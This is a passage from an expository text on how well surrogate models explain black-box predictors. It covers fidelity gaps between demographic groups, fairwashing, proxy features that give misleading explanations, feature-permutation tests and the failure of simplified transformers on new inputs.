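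| Prediction | Groups | Worst group below average: LIME | Additive formula | Tree | Between groups: LIME | Additive formula | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | 2 sexes | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 20.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam | 5 races | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 | 12.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care | 2 sexes | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | 2 races | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

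Balagopalan and colleagues summarise their results as fidelity gaps of up to 7% between groups and fidelity up to 21% below average for a disadvantaged group. The 21% comes from LIME, and the largest shortfall for a global surrogate is 13.5 points. The 7% fits the global surrogates, but LIME's gap on the income data is 20.6 points. For the logistic regressions, no group was more than 3.7 points below average with LIME or either global surrogate.

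SHAP divides a prediction among the features. It had no gaps when it used every feature, because the contributions add up exactly to the model's output. Gaps appeared when it used only some of the features, which is often necessary to keep an explanation readable.

The worst-described group can be the majority. With two groups, the first gap divided by the second equals the better-described group's share of the population. On the income data, this ratio is about a third for all three methods in the table. Women make up about a third of that dataset, so they are the better-described group, and the explanations were worse for men, who are the majority.

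Base rates probably explain part of this gap. The black boxes predicted high incomes for men more often than for women, so a surrogate could match more of the women simply by predicting a low income. Balagopalan and colleagues also measured fidelity by AUROC, the probability that the surrogate gives a higher score to a random case the black box labels positive than to a random case it labels negative. AUROC does not reward a surrogate for always choosing the common class, and by this measure LIME's gap between the sexes fell from 20.6 points to 3.0.

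AUROC can also reveal a gap that plain agreement does not. For the logistic regression that predicts death in intensive care, the tree's fidelity differed between the sexes by 1.2 points in agreement but 8.1 points in AUROC. An auditor who reported only one of the two measures could reach the wrong conclusion about either dataset.

### Where the gaps come from

If a surrogate describes a small group badly because it was trained on too few of the group's members, training it on more of them should help. Balagopalan and colleagues tested this by repeating records from smaller groups until every group had the same number, then refitting the trees. The fidelity gaps did not shrink on most datasets, and the gap for the logistic regression on the intensive-care data grew substantially. There was little reason to expect rebalancing to work on the income data, where the trees were already worse for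 the majority.

LIME improved more with a different method, which fits each local model twice and gives extra weight the second time to the cases the first fit got wrong. This reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, but the improvement was statistically significant only on the income data, and by a lenient standard.

On the bar-exam data, making the black-box network fairer by training it to give more similar predictions across races reduced the trees' gap in agreement from 7.4 points to 0.8. But the gap in AUROC rose from 5.8 to 7.0, so the trees still ranked people better in some groups than in others.

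Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, looked for causes by simulating 20,000 people in two groups and changing one property of the data at a time. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks and explained them with LIME. The largest gaps they found between the two groups, all for neural networks, were:

| Property of the data | Largest gap (points) |
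|---|---|
| The same feature affects the outcome differently in each group | 27.6 |
| The training data omit part of one group's range | 4.5 |
| The training data contain few members of one group | 1.6 |
| The model lacks a feature that affects the outcome | 1.6 |

The sizes depend on how strongly each property was changed, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. But it fits the disappointing results of rebalancing. On the real income data, gaps of 4.6 to 7.8 points remained when the training data had equal numbers of men and women.

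*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) tested six local explanation methods on three datasets and likewise found that differences between groups were more likely when the explained model was complex and non-linear. The 2026 review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* treats unequal explanation quality as a fairness problem in its own right.

Both experimental studies examined local explanations. Differences in how a model uses features across groups could be even harder for a global surrogate to capture, because it has to describe everyone at once, while LIME fits a new formula for each person. If the bank's model relies on savings for the self-employed and salary for everyone else, a tree with only a few splits will probably use them on salary, since that improves average fidelity more. Extra records for the self-employed would help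 only if they led the tree to split on employment status or savings.

### Consequences for decisions

Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law-school admissions officer who sees a model's prediction of whether an applicant will pass the bar, together with an explanation. With average fidelity at 85%, they varied the fidelity gap between men and women. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger gaps in the accuracy of the officer's decisions. They estimated that unequal explanations could cause more than 200 wrong decisions among the roughly 60,000 people who apply to American law schools in a typical year.

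The simulation assumes that explanations influence the officer as they influenced participants in an earlier study of a different task. It shows how much harm would follow if that assumption were true, but it is not evidence that real admissions officers behave this way.

Someone who uses a surrogate to check whether a model treats groups equally can underestimate the difference between them. Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, while the surrogate approves 58% and 48%. The approval gap is 20 points in the model but only 10 in the surrogate.

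Balagopalan and colleagues proved that the lost part always equals the difference between the groups' average errors. To see why, write 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. For applicant *i*, let the surrogate's error be

$$e_i = g(x_i) - f(x_i)$$

so that $e_i$ is +1 if only the surrogate approves, −1 if only the black box approves, and 0 if they agree. Averaging over a group shows that the surrogate's approval rate equals the black box's approval rate plus the group's average error. Subtracting group B from group A then gives

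$$\text{gap}(g) = \text{gap}(f) + (\bar{e}_A - \bar{e}_B)$$

In the example, the average errors are −2 points for group A and +8 points for group B. Their difference is −10, which reduces the gap from 20 points to 10. The equation holds for every surrogate, however accurate, so Balagopalan and colleagues were bound to find a perfect correlation when they checked it on real data.

The problem can occur even when fidelity is high. The surrogate in the example needs to disagree with the model about only 2% of group A and 8% of group B, which gives a fidelity of 95% if the groups are the same size.

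Equal fidelity does not prevent it either, because the theorem depends on the direction of the errors. Suppose another surrogate has 90% fidelity for both groups, wrongly refusing 10% of group A and wrongly approving 10% of group B. It approves 50% of each group, so the gap disappears. Conversely, a surrogate might be wrong about 30% of one group and still have the right approval rate, if half of its errors were approvals and half refusals.

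Per-group fidelity limits how far the surrogate's approval gap can be from the model's, because the two gaps can differ by at most the sum of the two groups' disagreement rates. If the surrogate matches the model on 95% of each group and has an approval gap of 10 points, the model's gap must lie between 0 and 20 points.

A company could exploit this freedom. *Fairwashing* (2019) is named after the practice of presenting a high-fidelity surrogate that is much less unfair than the black box. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) found surrogates on the census income and COMPAS data that were at least 50% less unfair than the black box, with little loss of fidelity. A regulator can avoid the problem by running the black box itself on the applicants and comparing approval rates. A surrogate might still help to explain any gap the regulator finds.

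### Using several tests at once

Some recent studies require a surrogate to pass more than one test. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, examined three neural networks, TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra, which can predict the labels of new rows in a table after being shown labelled rows, without any further training. For each network they proposed a simple rule that reproduces its predictions. They call a rule a faithful surrogate if it meets four conditions:

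1. *Its probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the network's.* This alone is not enough, because correlation ignores a constant error, as the R package's version of R² does.
2. *Its accuracy is within 3 points of the network's.* This alone is weak too, since two models that are each right 80% of the time can disagree on as many as 40% of cases.
3. *Its kappa with the network's predicted classes is at least 0.8 on held-out data.* A surrogate can't pass by always predicting the common class.
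4. *It survives an intervention.* The researchers change the network so that only the parts named in the rule keep working, and check that the rule still holds.

The rule for TabPFNv2 is a weighted vote. To classify a new row, the network gives each labelled row a weight at one late layer, and the rule adds up the weights for each label. When the researchers made these weights equal, the network's accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, the same as always choosing the most common class. The rule for TabICLv2 averages the network's internal descriptions of the rows with each label, then chooses the label whose average is closest to the new row's description.

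The rules met the joint standard on 40 of 49 datasets for TabPFNv2 and 43 for TabICLv2. For Mitra, a weighted vote had a correlation of 0.89, but Biloš and colleagues rejected it as a faithful surrogate because it was on average 4.5 points less accurate than the network.

The paper seems to judge TabPFNv2 more leniently. In another of its comparisons, TabPFNv2's rule was on average 5.0 points less accurate than the network, a larger gap than Mitra's. A rule can pass on 40 datasets and fail badly on the other nine, so counting passes and averaging the accuracy gap can lead to different verdicts. The correlation for TabPFNv2 also fell from 0.93 on two-class tasks to 0.80 on ten-class tasks, which is below the threshold.

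As a control, the researchers also applied each network's rule to the other networks. Accuracy usually fell sharply; applying TabPFNv2's vote to TabICLv2 lowered it by about 40 points. The rules therefore capture something specific to each network, rather than being generally good ways to predict labels. However, they depend on the network's internal weights or representations, so someone who can only query a model could apply the first three conditions but could not build these surrogates.

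In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) used a simpler safeguard by measuring fidelity before interpreting any features. They trained six language-model scorers to grade school essays on three writing prompts and two qualities, expression and conventions (such as grammar and punctuation). They described each essay by 61 measurable features and tried to reproduce the scores in four ways.

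| Surrogate | R² across the six scorers | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Features grouped by theory | 0.33–0.57 | essays used for fitting |
| Features grouped by correlation | 0.26–0.55 | essays used for fitting |
| Factor analysis | 0.43–0.86 | essays used for fitting |
| Random forest | 0.81–0.95 | new essays |

The forest did best on all six scorers, even though it was the only method tested on new essays. Hemenway and Wolfe examined which features it used only after establishing this. For each prompt, the forests for expression and conventions shared 75% to 90% of their 20 most important features, which suggests that the scorers treat the two qualities as less distinct than the grading guidelines do. If they had interpreted the theory-based groups instead, their summary would have missed at least 43% of the variation in the scores.

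The surrogate with high fidelity was a forest of 100 trees, which isn't readable, so Hemenway and Wolfe had to use SHAP to summarise it. The readable surrogates had low fidelity. Hemenway and Wolfe also chose the best of four candidates without setting a minimum R², so they would still have selected one if all four had scored below 0.5.

### Measures that disagree

Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the measures in their review into 41 groups and found no consensus on which are appropriate. The choice of measure can change the result. In *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluated explanations of models that read documents, the rankings of explanation methods from two faithfulness measures had no correlation with those from the others. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two measures to explanations that language models wrote for their answers. On average, the measures disagreed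 in 48% of cases about whether an explanation was faithful, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such measures often disagree because they test different claims. Suppose the bank's model refuses anyone with high debt or a missed payment, an applicant has both, and an explanation names only the debt. One common test keeps the debt and replaces the applicant's other facts with harmless values. The model still refuses, so the explanation passes. Another test replaces only the debt. The model still refuses because of the missed payment, so the explanation fails. The debt is sufficient but not necessary for a refusal, and the explanation doesn't specify which of the two it means.

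Shanklin and colleagues show that many measures differ in three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that anyone using a measure should justify these choices by the explanation's purpose.

Their main example is the notice that American lenders must send to people they refuse, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with a method that divides the applicant's score among the factors behind it. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The method splits the 4 equally, giving 2 each to the short history and the heavy use. A notice with room for two reasons would therefore name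 late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy use would remove the full 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice.

The notice is reasonable if its purpose is to divide responsibility for the score, but it leaves out the most useful information if its purpose is to help people find errors in their records or improve their chances. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notices supports comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, but does not settle how to treat factors that interact.

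Their argument covers explanations that score or select features for a single prediction, and their formal framework compares one input with altered copies of itself, so the argument doesn't apply directly to a global surrogate. A surrogate is also less ambiguous in one respect, because it gives a definite output for every input, which anyone can compare with the black box's output.

The builder still has to decide which inputs to test, whether to count all disagreements equally or record their direction, and whether to report an average or the worst group. A bank that wants to forecast how many of next year's applicants its model will refuse may need only the average signed error on recent applicants. A regulator looking for unequal treatment needs the direction of the errors in each group. If either also reads the surrogate to learn which features the model relies on, they again face the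 ambiguity that Shanklin and colleagues describe, which no comparison of outputs on the usual inputs will resolve.

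## Surrogates that agree with a model but give different reasons

In the earlier postcode example, a surrogate that split on income agreed with the model on 95% of applicants, even though the model ignored income. A surrogate can make this mistake even with perfect fidelity. Suppose the model approves applicants if property prices in their postcode are at least average. If income and local property prices always rise and fall together, a surrogate that approves everyone with at least an average income will agree with the model about every applicant.

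Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that a surrogate with perfect fidelity can mislead in this way. The proof is a single example, which fits the bank's case. Let $x_1$ be an applicant's income and $x_2$ the property prices in their postcode, both measured in standard deviations above or below the average. Each follows the standard Gaussian distribution (the usual bell curve), and $x_1 = x_2$ for every applicant. The model *f* and the surrogate *g* are

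$$f(x) = \mathbb{1}[x_2 \ge 0], \qquad g(x) = \mathbb{1}[x_1 \ge 0]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 (approve) if the condition in brackets holds and 0 (refuse) if it doesn't. Because $x_1 = x_2$, either both conditions hold or neither does. The two models therefore never disagree, and fidelity is exactly 1. Testing more applicants from the same population would not reveal the difference.

### When the features only nearly coincide

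Real features rarely match exactly. Suppose instead that income and property prices have a correlation of ρ. Property prices are then

$$x_2 = \rho\, x_1 + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; z$$

where *z* is a third standard Gaussian quantity, independent of income. If someone plots each applicant at the point $(x_1, z)$, the points spread out equally in all directions from the centre. The surrogate's boundary, $x_1 = 0$, and the model's boundary, $x_2 = 0$, are two straight lines through the centre, with an angle of arccos(ρ) between them. The models disagree only about applicants in the two opposite wedges between these lines. The wedges take up 2 arccos(ρ) of the full angle of 2π, so

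$$P(\text{agreement}) = 1 - \frac{\arccos(\rho)}{\pi}$$

| Correlation | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 79.5% |
| 0.95 | 89.9% |
| 0.99 | 95.5% |
| 0.9995 | 99.0% |

A surrogate that relies on a single substitute feature reaches 99% fidelity only if that feature has a correlation of 0.9995 with the one it replaces, which is rare. But a surrogate can combine several weaker substitutes. If five features each have a correlation of 0.8 with property prices, and their errors are independent, their average has a correlation of about 0.95. Using this average instead of one of the features raises fidelity from about 80% to about 90%.

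Lakkaraju and Bastani also give a condition under which a readable surrogate can omit a feature that the model uses. Suppose the best readable surrogate disagrees with the model on 2% of inputs, and some complex model without the feature disagrees with the original on 1%. Suppose also that leaving the feature out of the best readable surrogate for this second model raises their disagreement by 0.5 percentage points. The disagreement between two models is at most the sum of the disagreements along a chain linking them, so some readable surrogate without the feature disagrees with the original on no more than 2 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5% of inputs. The 1% counts twice because the argument passes from the original model to the second one and back.

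All these figures depend on the query distribution. If someone generates artificial applicants by drawing income and property prices independently, the correlation is 0 and the two models agree on only half of the applicants.

### Trust in a model that used race and gender

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether such surrogates mislead people, using the records of about 32,000 American defendants released on bail. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. The students most often chose to leave out race and gender, and to include earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court.

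The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the popular features, along with three surrogates for it. The model was a readable set of rules, so they could also show it to people directly. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one surrogate and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Includes race and gender | Includes jail terms and failures to appear | Would trust the model |
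|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | yes | no | 9.1% |
| Surrogate | 98.9% | yes | yes | 10% |
| Surrogate | 97.3% | no | no | 70% |
| Surrogate | 98.2% | no | yes | 88% |

The fidelities of the second and fourth rows differ by only 0.7 points, but trust rises from 10% to 88%. The students' written reasons mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared. Warning the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, did not prevent the effect.

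Each group had only about ten people. The 70% is probably seven students out of ten, which has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 93%. The groups were still large enough to distinguish 70% from the 9.1%, which is probably one student out of 11. The difference between 70% and 88% is too small to support Lakkaraju and Bastani's suggestion that including the popular features increased trust further.

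The participants were students answering a hypothetical question, and only 16 of the original 47 said they knew bail decisions in depth. Judges might ask for more evidence before relying on a summary. The students had already told the researchers which features they objected to, so they unsurprisingly rejected rules containing them. More importantly, students who saw the other two surrogates had no way to tell that the model used those features, even though both surrogates matched it on more than 97% of cases.

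The fairer-looking surrogates in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* could mislead people in a similar way.

### Misleading surrogates without intent

A surrogate can name the wrong features even if its builder tries to find the right ones. Rudin gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. ProPublica fitted a linear formula to the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Race had a large coefficient, and ProPublica concluded that being African American raised a defendant's score even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that this formula was a surrogate, which "might use completely different features" from the model it imitates.

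ProPublica's formula assumed that each extra year of age changes the score by the same amount. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, used the lowest scores at each age to estimate that the general score falls by 0.056 a year up to the age of 33, 0.032 a year until 50 and 0.021 a year after that. A straight line can't fit this curve. Because race is correlated with age in these records, including race in a linear formula can correct some of the resulting errors, so race can have a nonzero coefficient even if COMPAS ignores it.

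They then subtracted the estimated effect of age and tried to predict the rest of each score, with and without race. The table gives the root mean square error, which measures the typical size of the prediction errors.

| Method | General score, without race | General score, with race | Violence score, without race | Violence score, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.572 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.463 |
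| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.520 | 0.506 | 0.450 | 0.439 |
| Support vector machine | 0.522 | 0.514 | 0.461 | 0.447 |

For every model that used race, another did almost as well without it. Rudin and colleagues therefore hypothesize that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

The table doesn't fully support that conclusion. Including race reduced the error in all eight comparisons, by between 1.5% and 3%. The public records lack whole parts of the COMPAS questionnaire, including the questions about work, education and drug use, and race may have stood in for those answers. COMPAS may also rely heavily on some of the missing answers, which may themselves be proxies for race. The scores alone can't show whether COMPAS uses race, even when a surrogate without race is accurate.

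Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of "explanations". This would discourage readers from assuming that the model uses the same features as the surrogate. They would still have to find out by other means which features the model uses.

### How many surrogates fit equally well

When many different models perform equally well, statisticians call it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. In the bank's case, where income and property prices coincide, a surrogate can use either feature or any weighted average of the two. All of these infinitely many surrogates have 100% fidelity, and testing them on applicants from this population cannot show which one has the right weights.

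Correlated features seem to be a common cause of these differences. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) studied this in predictors trained on gene data, and the same reasoning applies to surrogates. It found that models fell into groups whose explanations pointed to different genes, although accuracy differed between the groups by at most 0.29 percentage points. In artificial data, duplicating one informative signal was enough to produce several explanations. Transforming the real gene data to remove the correlations merged the groups into one.

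The surrogate trees for breast lesions described earlier, which split first on shape or on margin depending on the random seed, are another example.

### Asking about a named feature

People who worry about a particular feature can ask MUSE for a surrogate organised around it. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more students explore the bail model this way, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six (17%) then trusted the model, close to the 9.1% of students who trusted it after seeing the model itself.

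Six people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result makes sense because a surrogate that has to describe each race separately can't leave race out. However, the method requires the user to know which feature to ask about. Most people would think of race, but they might not think of a fungal nail infection, which affected the diabetes forest's predictions.

A surrogate can also suggest that a model uses a feature when it does not. Suppose a model uses only the number of earlier arrests, and one group has more arrests on average. A surrogate organised by group may predict "high risk" for that group and "low risk" for the other, although the model never uses group membership. The surrogate may correctly describe the average prediction for each group, but a reader could easily draw the same conclusion from it as ProPublica did from its formula. Asking about a feature is therefore a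 good way to find where to investigate, but a separate test is needed to establish whether the model uses it.

### Changing features independently

The direct test is to change one feature, leave the others alone and see whether the black box's output changes. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, discuss a measure of this kind. For feature *j*, it is

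$$\tau'_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(f(x'_j, x_{-j}) - f(x)\big)^2\big]$$

Here $x'_j$ is a new value for the feature, drawn independently of the applicant's other features, $x_{-j}$. If the model outputs only 0 or 1, the measure is half the share of outputs that change. It is zero only if the model doesn't depend on the feature.

For the example with income and property prices, the test gives a clear answer:

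| Feature replaced | Model's outputs that change | Surrogate's outputs that change |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0% | 50% |
| Property prices | 50% | 0% |

This test works even though the two models agree on every real applicant. The analyst has to run it on the bank's black-box model, because testing only the surrogate would show that the surrogate uses income but not whether the bank's model does.

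Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show how much the choice of test matters in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They trained a linear model on health records from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. They then divided its predictions among the features in two ways, both using Shapley values, the method behind SHAP. This method needs to estimate the model's output when only some features are known. One version fills in the unknown features independently of the known ones, and it gave body mass index no credit. The other fills them in with values typical of people who share the known ones, and it gave body mass index credit because that feature carries information about waist size and the other features the model uses.

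Chen and colleagues also compared the two versions on a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them to their averages, in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much more when they used the independent version's ranking than when they used the other's. The other version sometimes assigns importance to a feature that the model doesn't use, and changing such a feature doesn't affect the prediction.

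They argue that the second version is still useful for learning about the world. In a test with simulated drug responses, it identified more of the genes that mattered when the model had picked only some of a group of correlated genes. A surrogate fitted to ordinary records has a similar bias towards the patterns in the data, because its training does not separate the features the model uses from those correlated with them.

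### Impossible inputs

Changing features independently, like TREPAN's feature-by-feature draws, can create impossible records, such as the retired children that Borgonovo and colleagues mention. These records can exaggerate a feature's importance. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) examined random forests trained on two correlated features, whose values lay close to a diagonal line. Shuffling one feature spread the test points over the whole square. Far from the diagonal, the forest had no training data, and its predictions could change a great deal even if the shuffled feature was irrelevant to the true outcome. The forest does depend on the feature there, so the test is right in a narrow sense, but a reader may wrongly conclude that the feature matters for ordinary people.

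Some methods make more realistic changes. One from Borgonovo and colleagues converts each feature to its rank on a bell curve, predicts it from the other features, shuffles only the part they can't predict, and converts the result back. New values therefore never fall outside the range in the data. If the correlations have a particular Gaussian form, the new records follow the same distribution as the real ones. Another method changes a feature only in small steps. For example, it compares the model's outputs at a debt of 40% and 45% for applicants whose debt is already between those values.

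Realistic changes make the test less sensitive. Suppose income and property prices have a correlation of 0.95, and the analyst redraws property prices from values typical for each applicant's income. The output of the bank's model then changes for 14% of applicants, compared with 50% if the new prices ignore income. Redrawing income still changes nothing, so the test identifies the right feature, although it needs more queries. If the two features coincide exactly, no realistic change is possible, and the analyst can distinguish the model from the surrogate only by testing impossible applicants. An analyst can run both kinds of test and report the results separately. A feature that matters only under unrealistic changes may be unimportant for today's applicants, but the model still uses it.

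Neither kind of test shows whether a model treats groups equally. If a bank removes race from the inputs, changing an applicant's race can't alter the output, but the model may still refuse one group more often because it uses postcodes. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) explains that looking at applicants of a given race also provides information about every feature associated with race, whereas changing race alone breaks those associations. Comparing the model's own approval rates across groups, as described earlier, is the way to check for unequal outcomes.

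The tests also don't show how the model turns its inputs into an answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined neural networks trained on simple logical tasks and small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several parts of a network could reproduce its behaviour, and several algorithms were consistent with its internal workings. So even full access to a model may not yield a unique account of its reasoning. The question of which inputs can change the output is narrower and has a definite answer.

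### Reporting the range

People who have only a model's recorded outputs, as ProPublica did, can't change its inputs. They can still report what all the well-fitting surrogates have in common. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure how much a model relies on a group of features by

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{\text{average error after scrambling the features}}{\text{average error before}}$$

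A reliance of 1 means that scrambling leaves the error unchanged, and 2 means that it doubles the error. They then find the lowest and highest reliance among all models in a chosen class whose error is close to that of a good reference model.

They applied this to the COMPAS violence scores of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, using a flexible class of curved formulas. They allowed squared error to increase by up to about 10%.

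| Features | Reference model | Lowest reliance | Highest reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| Age, earlier offences and whether the charge is a felony | 2.78 | 1.77 | 3.61 |

The data leave a good deal of uncertainty about how much a good surrogate relies on race and sex. The reference model relies on them slightly, but one good surrogate can ignore them entirely, while another can rely on them enough for scrambling to raise its error by 56%. The data do firmly show that every good surrogate in the class relies on age, earlier offences and the charge, since scrambling these raises the error by at least 77%.

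To apply these ranges to COMPAS, Fisher and colleagues have to assume that at least one well-fitting model in their class relies on each group of features as much as COMPAS does, including through proxies missing from the data. Nobody outside the company can check this. The range also depends on the class and the allowed error, and a narrow class can make the answer look more certain than it is. Scrambling creates unrealistic combinations of feature values here too. Fisher and colleagues describe a version that scrambles a feature only among people who are otherwise alike, but such matches are rare when there are many features. The range is also hard to compute for some models, including neural networks.

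The same approach works for other conclusions people draw from surrogates. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* computed the range of unfairness among linear surrogates at each level of fidelity, and found a wider range on census income data than on COMPAS data. If all high-fidelity surrogates show about the same unfairness, a regulator has less reason to worry about which one a company chose to publish.

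An analyst who can't compute the full range can at least fit the surrogate twice, with and without the disputed feature. When Fisher and colleagues refitted their model without race and sex, its error on new defendants fell by 6%. Refitting it without age, earlier offences and the charge raised the error by 87%. Publishing both surrogates with their fidelities would let readers see whether the disputed feature is needed to match the model. If it isn't, readers can't tell from either surrogate alone whether the model uses it.

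## Whether a surrogate still holds on new inputs

A bank that fits a surrogate to last year's applicants may still be using it next year, after opening in a new region or during a recession. The fidelity score covers only the test inputs, which may be very different from the new applicants.

Suppose the bank's model scores applicants by income alone. The score rises by one point for every 1,000 of income up to 60,000, then falls at the same rate. All the applicants on record earn between 20,000 and 60,000, so a straight line fits their scores perfectly.

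| Income | Model's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 30 | 30 |
| 50,000 | 50 | 50 |
| 60,000 | 60 | 60 |
| 70,000 | 50 | 70 |
| 80,000 | 40 | 80 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 100 |

The surrogate's R² is 1 on the recorded incomes. On incomes spread evenly between 60,000 and 100,000, the average squared error is 2,133 and the variance of the model's scores is 133, so R² is 1 − 2,133/133, or −15. Testing on held-out records would not have revealed the problem, because they come from the same range as the rest. Outside that range, a surrogate's predictions depend on its form rather than on what the black box does there. A surrogate tree would also fail, but differently, because it would give everyone above its last threshold the same score.

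*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats explanations in general as surrogates for a declared set of queries, and notes that explanations that fit equally well can diverge arbitrarily on unseen data. Adding queries can only reduce the number of surrogates that agree perfectly. In the example, one query at 80,000 rules out the straight line.

Fidelity doesn't always fall on new inputs. In its study of Californian house prices, *Faithful to What?* fitted both the network and its linear surrogate only to areas in the middle 80% of incomes. Fidelity was much lower in the poorest areas, but in the richest tenth it was about the same as in the middle. In that richest tenth, the surrogate predicted prices better than the network, with a typical error of 0.84 against 0.93, although it had been worse in the middle, at 0.72 against 0.52. Anyone who used the surrogate to judge how well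 the network predicts prices in rich areas would have been too optimistic, even though fidelity had barely changed.

### A test with nested brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test of this problem in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to predict the next symbol in sentences made only of brackets. The sentences used 20 types of bracket, correctly matched and nested up to ten deep, so ([]{}) is valid but ([)] is not. They scored the models on closing brackets that came at least ten positions after the brackets they closed, which requires keeping track of which type is still open.

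At each position, the second of the network's two layers computed a list of 32 numbers called a query and compared it with a similar list, called a key, for each earlier position. The better the match, the more attention it gave that position. The trained network used this to find the most recent bracket that was still open.

Friedman and colleagues simplified this layer in three ways and left the rest of the network alone:

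- *Clustering.* They ran k-means on the queries and keys from 1,000 training sentences, then replaced every query and key with the nearest cluster centre.
- *Fewer dimensions.* They found the directions in which the same queries and keys vary most, and kept only the first few.
- *Single-position attention.* They gave all the attention to the best-matching position instead of spreading it over several. This needs no data.

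They then compared each simplified network's predictions with the original's.

| Test sentences | Original's accuracy | Four dimensions | Single-position attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pattern of opening and closing, with different bracket types | perfect | nearly 100% agreement | close agreement |
| New patterns | almost perfect | much lower agreement | close agreement |
| Deeper nesting than in training | about 75% | lower agreement | lower agreement, slightly more accurate than the original |

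Someone who studied the four-dimensional version would conclude that the network can't handle new patterns, although it handles them almost perfectly. Clustering gives the same false impression. Single-position attention instead makes the network look better at deep nesting than it is.

The directions with the most variation encode nesting depth only coarsely, including whether it is odd or even. The simplified networks tended to attend to a position an even number of places from the right one, which suggests that they kept the odd-or-even information but lost the exact depth. On easy sentences that is probably enough to find the right bracket. An eight-dimensional version made much the same mistakes as the original at shallow depths, but failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The original's own errors at great depth came partly from attention spreading to other positions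 even when the best match was correct. Single-position attention prevents this spread, so a network simplified that way does not reproduce this weakness of the original.

The sentences with familiar patterns had at most 30 symbols, while training sentences could have up to 512. When Friedman and colleagues drew fresh sentences from the training distribution, nearly all of them had new patterns, and the results almost matched those for long sentences with new patterns. An ordinary held-back sample would therefore have shown the fall in agreement. The score on familiar patterns was high because those sentences were unusually easy, so the fall does not reflect a change in the inputs. The test with deeper nesting is better evidence about inputs that are unlike the training data.

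### Predicting computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on a more practical task, predicting the next character of a computer program. They trained four-layer transformers on about 200,000 Java functions and tested them on other Java functions and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. Each layer had four attention heads, which are separate copies of the matching mechanism. They reduced the dimensions of one head at a time.

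Agreement between the surrogate and the original model was consistently higher on Java than on the other languages, and the difference was statistically significant. Agreement did not drop noticeably on more deeply nested Java functions, perhaps because other clues in human-written code show which bracket comes next.

The drop was small when the model was predicting spaces or Java's reserved words, which depend mostly on nearby text, and larger when it was predicting closing brackets or names that had appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one head to 16 dimensions reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in another language. This head seems to copy names by finding where a similar stretch of text occurred before. Copying requires an exact match, so a rough version of the mechanism is more likely to fail.

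In a third task, models translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands. The simplified versions still agreed with the original models when a familiar type of instruction used a new verb, but agreed slightly less when the sequences were longer than in training. A simplified version can stay faithful under one kind of change and fail under another, so a single test on new inputs isn't enough.

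### What carries over to ordinary surrogates

Friedman and colleagues made these simplified networks by simplifying part of a model's internal workings and keeping the rest, so they are not surrogates in the usual sense. A surrogate tree or rule set reproduces only the model's outputs. We therefore can't use the size of the drops to predict how a surrogate for a bank's model would perform. The explanation based on discarded directions doesn't apply either, because a tree has no such directions.

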